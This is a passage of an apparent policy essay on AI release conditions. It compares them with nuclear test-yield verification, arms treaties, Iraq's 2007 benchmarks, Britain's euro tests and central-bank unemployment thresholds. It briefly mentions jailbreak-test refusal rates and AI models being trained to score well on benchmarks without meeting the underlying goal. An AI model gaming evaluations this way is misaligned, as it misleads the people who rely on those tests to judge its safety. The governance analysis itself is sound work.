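Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that seismologists worked out from explosions of known size.

In the 1980s, estimates of an explosion's size were commonly thought to be accurate to within a factor of two, so a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would usually give an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons. An estimate of 200 was therefore weak evidence of a violation. If a country set off every large test right at the limit, about half of the estimates would exceed it.

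A subtler problem was that *a* depends on the rock. Seismologists knew the yields of American tests in Nevada, but the ground there weakens seismic waves more than the ground at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does. The same explosion therefore registered as larger in Kazakhstan. If *b* is 0.75 and analysts set *a* too low by 0.2, they will overestimate every yield by a factor of 10<sup>0.2/0.75</sup>, or about 1.85, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of 277. Averaging over more tests reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias, much as a larger sample of prompts can't correct a biased grader.

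From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed and thought the government's method inflated Soviet yields. The two governments had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, which helped with accidents but could not settle the dispute over how to estimate yields.

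The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over test yields by measuring the explosions up close. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site. They buried a cable near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. A protocol signed in June 1990 kept the treaty's limit at 150 kilotons but gave each country the right to take such measurements at any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site of any test with a planned yield above 35. The treaty entered into force that December, and within two years both countries had stopped testing.

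This may be the most useful of the three cases for AI. The limit was a precise number, but accusations continued for years because each side relied on a poor measurement made from outside. Access eventually helped, as did a trial run in which both sides could compare methods before anything depended on the result.

### What AI writers take from arms control

Citing the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration, Brundage thinks militaries may one day test one another's AI systems directly, to avoid an inflated fear of hostile intent that could lead to a war neither side wants. He would start with well-publicised pilot tests of companies' systems, because the trust needed for military tests doesn't exist yet. He also points out that inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without giving away trade secrets. He proposes a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who report what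 inspectors miss, such as a secret data centre.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, but it is easier to monitor because it requires specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The United States made a similar choice before the SALT negotiations. Around 1966, it shifted its attention from missiles to launchers because launchers were easier to monitor, although missiles do the damage.

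The proposed limits differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10<sup>21</sup> operations, Bilge 10<sup>23</sup>, Trager and colleagues 10<sup>24</sup>, and the campaign group PauseAI 10<sup>25</sup>. These limits would also have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number. Heim and Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months, more often than any of the treaties above ever changed.

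Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable". This is a large improvement on a company policy because someone other than the developer would make the decision. But like SALT I, the proposal combines a limit that people can count with a word they may not agree on. The computing threshold only determines who gets audited, and the institutes would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

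Institutes from rival countries might well disagree about that, so the network would need a rule for ties and a default for who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, while the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He suggests starting from a result that would persuade almost anyone, such as success in a trial like Karnofsky's ideal one, and working backwards to a test that is practical to run. Agreeing on such a result in advance would define "unacceptable" more clearly than adding another adjective.

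Some advocates of a pause would set the limit by breakout time, an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other governments time to react. It capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The cap had to be that low because a country that has reached 20 percent has already done nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

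AI development may follow the same pattern if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a dangerous capability is three steps away, the first step takes 12 months, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. A limit at today's level leaves 21 months of warning, but a limit two steps further on leaves only 3, even though a model at that limit is still harmless in itself. Breakout time is a version of Karnofsky's buffer measured in months, and how quickly it shrinks is a reason to put the buffer well below the tripwire.

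The margin is much harder to calculate for AI. Inspectors can use the size of a country's uranium stockpile and the centrifuges it has to work out how fast it could enrich uranium. No comparable formula shows how close a developer is to a dangerous model, and informed people's estimates differ by many years. Restoring the margin would also be difficult. Iran could ship uranium abroad while inspectors watched, but a developer that deletes a model's weights can't easily prove that no copy remains, and nobody can recall a published training method.

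### Where the comparison fails

The treaties bound rivals who wrote the text together and monitored each other. With most AI release conditions, a single party writes the condition, runs the test and judges the result. The closest parallel in the SALT record is the American statement on heavy missiles, which the United States wrote and interpreted alone, and which did not stop the Soviet Union from deploying the SS-19. But a developer that sets a condition on its own releases can keep it if it wants to, whereas the United States was trying to restrain another country.

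Competitors could supply some of the missing scrutiny, since they have the skill to test one another's public models and a motive to find faults. A forum where developers could challenge one another's findings, and had to answer challenges within a month, would copy the more useful part of the commission. Some challenges would be frivolous. The Soviets raised five issues under SALT I, and Graybeal considered only one legitimate, though he was hardly neutral. Competitors might also agree not to challenge one another, which the United States and the Soviet Union had less reason to do.

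Arms control treaties had to deal with abilities, as AI policy does, as well as with objects such as silos. "ABM mode" and multiple warheads were questions of ability, and negotiators handled them by limiting or counting tests. These rules worked because missile tests are visible and hard to avoid. Graybeal listed the drawbacks of cheating, which included delays and a less reliable weapon if its maker couldn't test it properly. An AI developer faces neither problem, because it can test a model thousands of times inside its own data centre, and a rival will see nothing until the release.

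The treaties were also harder to leave than a company policy is to amend. Under the Interim Agreement, a country that wanted to withdraw had to give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events it believed had jeopardised its supreme interests. A waiting period for loosening a release condition would have a similar effect, but it would have to cover models already in training. Otherwise the developer could announce the change early and finish the model after the wait.

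## Other public commitments that depended on a test

Governments and central banks, like AI developers, have set conditions on their own later decisions, sometimes publishing the test and naming who would judge whether it was met. Writers on AI have drawn on arms control but don't seem to have used the three cases below, so the comparisons with release conditions are new and untested.

### Eighteen benchmarks for Iraq

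In early 2007 President George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq to give its government time to reconcile the country's factions. That May the U.S. Congress passed a law under which American strategy "shall be conditioned on the Iraqi government meeting benchmarks", and it listed 18 of them. Eight concerned legislation and political rights, nine security, and one reconstruction spending.

Congress required the president to say whether Iraq was making "satisfactory progress" towards each benchmark, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to say whether Iraq had met each one. They reported ten days apart in September 2007. GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) counted 3 benchmarks as met, 4 as partially met and 11 as not met. The White House's *Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) rated progress satisfactory on 9 and unsatisfactory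 on 7, and left 2 unrated because the White House thought the preconditions for them didn't exist yet.

The two sets of verdicts are largely consistent, even though three out of 18 sounds like failure and nine out of 18 sounds like a country halfway there.

| GAO's verdict | White House: satisfactory | White House: not satisfactory | White House: not rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partially met | 4 | 0 | 0 |
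| Not met | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The White House was satisfied with every benchmark that GAO considered at least partially met, and GAO agreed that Iraq had failed all seven benchmarks the White House marked unsatisfactory. They differed substantially on only two benchmarks, and even on those they mostly agreed about the facts.

One of the two benchmarks was a law to ease the ban on former members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party holding public jobs. GAO and the White House both knew that Iraq's leaders had agreed on a draft on 26 August and that parliament hadn't passed it. GAO therefore marked the benchmark as not met. The White House had asked whether the trend since January was positive and "tracking toward satisfactory accomplishment in the near term". It called the progress satisfactory, citing the agreement and the more than 45,000 former soldiers who had received pensions or returned to service.

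The other was the review of Iraq's constitution. A parliamentary committee had proposed amendments but left the powers of the presidency and the status of the disputed city of Kirkuk unresolved. The White House was satisfied because the committee was still working. GAO required a vote in parliament and, if that succeeded, a referendum before it would count the benchmark as met. Neither vote had taken place.

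GAO had a stricter question to answer, but it still had to interpret that question. The law required GAO to report only whether each benchmark had been met, and GAO added a "partially met" category for 14 of the 18. One benchmark called for "all" of the planned joint security stations in Baghdad, which Iraqi and American-led forces staffed together. GAO decided that "nearly all" was enough and counted the benchmark as met with 32 of the 34 stations.

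GAO also depended on the departments whose work it was checking. After the Defense Department commented on a draft, GAO raised two ratings from "not met" to "partially met", one on army brigades for Baghdad and the other on safe havens for outlaws. It refused to change its view of sectarian violence, where the facts were in dispute. GAO said that sectarian attacks are hard to count because the attackers' motives are often unknown, and that daily attacks on civilians had stayed about the same for six months. Ten days later, the White House said that sectarian attacks and deaths had fallen by more than half since December 2006.

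The benchmark on independent Iraqi units relied on a military rating whose top level had meant that a unit was fully capable of independent operations. In 2006, before Congress wrote the law, the American-led command removed the words "fully" and "independent" from that definition, and Defense Department officials couldn't give GAO a reason. The number of top-rated army units still fell between March and July 2007.

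The White House also argued that the benchmarks were poor proxies for reconciliation. Iraq had no law on sharing oil revenue, for example, but the central government was already distributing the money to the provinces. The argument was reasonable, since Congress presumably wanted reconciliation more than statutes. But the administration made it after Iraq had failed to pass most of the laws, and reconciliation is much harder for an outsider to check than the passage of a law.

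The law attached few consequences to either verdict. It withheld certain economic aid unless the president certified progress on every benchmark, but let him waive the requirement if he sent Congress a justification. Bush waived it in *Memorandum on Waiver of Limitation on Obligation and Expenditure of $642.5 Million*. The president only had to report whether the results called for changes to the strategy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House caps week with Iraq report*, the September report lost importance as the administration put off key decisions until March 2008. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that by October 2008 the administration was claiming that Iraq had achieved almost all the major legislative benchmarks. If that is true, many of the promises were late rather than broken, but no one can tell the two apart when a condition has no deadline.

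An AI release condition should say whether a model must have met the standard or only be moving towards it. OpenAI supported its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra largely with evidence of progress, such as a refusal rate of 91.5 percent in one set of jailbreak tests, far above its predecessor's. If OpenAI had required 99 percent, judging progress, as the White House did, would have led to a rating of "satisfactory". Judging whether the condition had been met, as GAO did, would have led to "not met", because Astra would still have failed 8.5 times as often as the condition allowed. Progress is worth reporting, but developers still need to judge whether the model is good enough.

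### Five tests for joining the euro

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government said it favoured joining the euro in principle, if the economic case was "clear and unambiguous". Gordon Brown, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, set five tests for this, and the department he ran, the Treasury, judged whether they were met. It immediately found that Britain wasn't ready. Britain's official interest rate was 7 percent, while the equivalent rates in Germany and France were just above 3 percent.

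According to Eurofound, an EU agency, Labour promised before the 2001 election to reassess the tests within two years of winning. If the Treasury said yes, voters would still make the final decision in a referendum. Brown gave the results to Parliament on 9 June 2003, and his verdict on each test is in Hansard (2003), the official record of debates.

| Test | Question | Verdict in June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
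| Convergence | Could Britain live comfortably with euro interest rates for good? | Not met |
| Flexibility | Could the economy cope if problems arose? | Not met |
| Investment | Would firms have better conditions for investing in Britain? | Would be met if the first two were |
| Financial services | How would entry affect the City of London? | Met |
| Growth, stability and jobs | Would entry promote them? | Would be met if the first two were |

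The decision therefore depended almost entirely on convergence and flexibility, and Brown had set no figure for either. The gap between British and euro area short-term interest rates had shrunk from 4 percentage points to about 1.75. Because the test didn't specify how small the gap had to be, the Treasury could have defended a yes at 1.75 points or a no at half a point. On flexibility, Brown said that "we cannot be certain" there was enough of it yet.

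The European Union's own requirements for joining the euro, the Maastricht criteria, set numerical limits on measures such as inflation and government borrowing. Brown said Britain met the criteria for convergence "quite comfortably". Britain could therefore meet those criteria and still fail the government's own convergence test, which had no numerical limits.

However, the discretion favoured keeping Britain out of the euro when there was doubt, because Brown called joining irreversible and put the burden of proof on the case for entry. In the terms used for AI, this made the five tests a safety condition.

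The Treasury published 18 supporting studies with its assessment. The best defence of the tests is that this work made the decision more rigorous. Balls (2003), then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, presents the tests in *Why The Five Economic Tests?* as a guard against politicians who neglect the economics of a big decision. He had in mind earlier British currency mistakes, such as the return to the gold standard in 1925.

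The economics gave critics an argument they could dispute step by step, which a bare statement that convergence was insufficient would not have done. In Brown's housing example, a boom raises British inflation by 1 percentage point. Outside the euro, the Bank of England would tend to raise interest rates by about 1.5 points, so real interest rates (after inflation) would rise by 0.5 points and cool the boom. Inside the euro, Britain would make up about a fifth of the area's economy, so its boom would add only about 0.2 points to the area's inflation. The European Central Bank would raise rates by about 0.3 points, and real rates in Britain would fall by roughly 0.7 points (0.3 − 1), making borrowing cheaper during the boom.

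The Treasury also published evidence that favoured joining. It estimated that trade with the euro area might grow by as much as 50 percent over 30 years, and that lower transaction costs would save about £1 billion a year. In the IMF working paper *Assessing the Assessment*, Cottarelli and Escolano (2004) checked the Treasury's work against their own framework for deciding whether and when to join a currency area. In their abstract, they called its breadth and depth "impressive by any standard". They also found areas that the Treasury should explore further, though covering them wouldn't necessarily have changed the conclusion.

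The test remained vague even though the studies were good. Michael Howard, the opposition's economic spokesman, asked how long after the planned housing reforms anyone would be able to judge that convergence had occurred, and the test contained no figure from which to work out an answer. The judgement also stayed inside one department. The Treasury did the work and circulated it to the rest of the Cabinet on 29 May, 11 days before Brown's statement, according to a written answer in Hansard (2003).

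Dave Ramsden, who led the Treasury's work on the tests, argues that later events showed the decision to stay out of the euro was right and that the Treasury's growing control of the decision helped, although he accepts that the department missed some issues. He may well be right about the euro, but a Chancellor who had opposed entry from the start could have used the same tests to reach the same verdict, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the tests were responsible for it.

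An AI developer that wants to keep a broad condition, such as Anthropic's "strong argument", could publish studies as the Treasury did, but it should publish them early enough for outsiders to respond before the decision, and include those that count against release. The Treasury released its evidence on the day of the verdict. This did little harm, because the verdict was to wait and critics had years to change the government's mind. A developer that publishes its system card on launch day gives critics the evidence only after the risk has begun, and if it has released the weights, it can't take them back.

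### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England used much more precise tests. After the financial crisis, both had cut their interest rates almost to zero and wanted to persuade people that borrowing would stay cheap. The Fed had been naming a date until which it expected to keep rates low, most recently mid-2015. On 12 December 2012, its rate-setting committee replaced the date with an unemployment threshold. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment, then 7.7 percent, was above 6.5 percent, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead and that people's longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable.

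Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, stressed that 6.5 percent was a threshold and not a trigger. If *u* is the unemployment rate, the two rules are:

trigger: if *u* ≤ 6.5, raise interest rates

threshold: if *u* > 6.5, do not raise interest rates

With this threshold, the committee promises not to raise rates before unemployment falls to 6.5 percent. After that, it can raise them or leave them alone.

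AI developers use the word "threshold" differently. A capability threshold is supposed to work as a trigger, because a model that crosses it must get stronger safeguards. The central banks' thresholds are closer to a limit in a safety condition, such as the 1 serious excess in 1,000 tasks in the clause redrafted earlier. The developer must not release a model above that limit, but doesn't have to release one below it. A developer should say which kind of threshold it means, since an executive under pressure could easily treat a passed test as a decision to launch.

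The Bank of England followed on 7 August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8 percent. It said it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. It also published three conditions, known as knockouts, that would override this guidance.

| Knockout | Who judged it |
|---|---|
| Inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher | Monetary Policy Committee |
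| Medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored" | Monetary Policy Committee |
| Low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators couldn't contain by other means | Financial Policy Committee |

If any of these occurred, the link to 7 percent would lapse, though rates wouldn't automatically rise. The first knockout was well drafted, with a number, a period and a probability, but it still depended on the committee's own forecast. The other two relied on words like "sufficiently" and "significant". The third was at least judged by a separate committee, although the Bank's governor chaired both.

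The Bank never used the knockouts, but the unemployment threshold itself caused trouble. The Bank had expected unemployment to take about three years to fall to 7 percent, but it was down to 7.1 percent in the three months to November 2013. In America it was 6.7 percent by February 2014. Neither the Bank nor the Federal Reserve thought its economy was ready for higher rates.

Both had chosen unemployment because it is a familiar sign of slack, meaning workers and equipment that an economy could use but doesn't. But unemployment is only loosely linked to slack. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Take a labour force of 1,000 people, of whom 77 are unemployed, a rate of 7.7 percent. If 13 of them give up looking, 64 out of 987 are unemployed, and the rate falls just below 6.5 percent without anyone finding a job. Some of the fall in America came from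 people leaving the labour force, though many of them were retiring. In Britain, employment grew strongly, but many part-time workers wanted more hours and pay was rising slowly.

The Bank replaced its threshold in February 2014. It estimated that spare capacity was still 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP and said it would try to use this up before raising rates. The Fed dropped its threshold in March and said it would instead consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. The new guidance probably described both central banks' aims better, but it was harder to check. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but spare capacity has to be estimated, and the Bank used its own estimate.

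The Fed immediately had trouble with an undefined term. It said rates would probably stay near zero for a "considerable time" after it stopped buying bonds. When a reporter asked what this meant, Janet Yellen, who had just succeeded Bernanke, suggested about six months, and share prices fell. The Fed stopped buying bonds in October 2014 and first raised rates more than 13 months later.

Both central banks probably changed their conditions to correct them, although the changes looked like relaxations because they came just before the conditions would have started to matter. The banks had promised not to raise rates too early, and they kept that promise by a wide margin. The Fed waited until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. The Bank's next move was a cut, in August 2016, and it didn't raise rates until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent. By contrast, Anthropic's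 change in February 2026 freed the company from a promise that might soon have become burdensome.

The Fed also published a dissent by Narayana Kocherlakota, a committee member. He voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent. AI developers rarely disclose who objected to a change in their policies, or why.

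The unemployment figures had advantages that few AI benchmarks share. Government statisticians produced them independently of the central banks, with methods refined over decades, and the economy was not being trained to score well on them, as an AI model can be on a benchmark. Even so, the Bank's threshold lasted six months and the Fed's fifteen. A developer that ties releases to a score should therefore expect the score to stop representing what the developer cares about. It should write down in advance what that is and what would show that the score no longer tracks it.

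Knockouts would be a good way to do this if they could make the condition stricter but not looser. For example, the developer that limits serious excesses to 1 in 1,000 tasks could add that a passing result doesn't count if the outside reviewer finds a harmful kind of action that the definition misses. The developer would then have to correct the definition and rerun the test before releasing the model.
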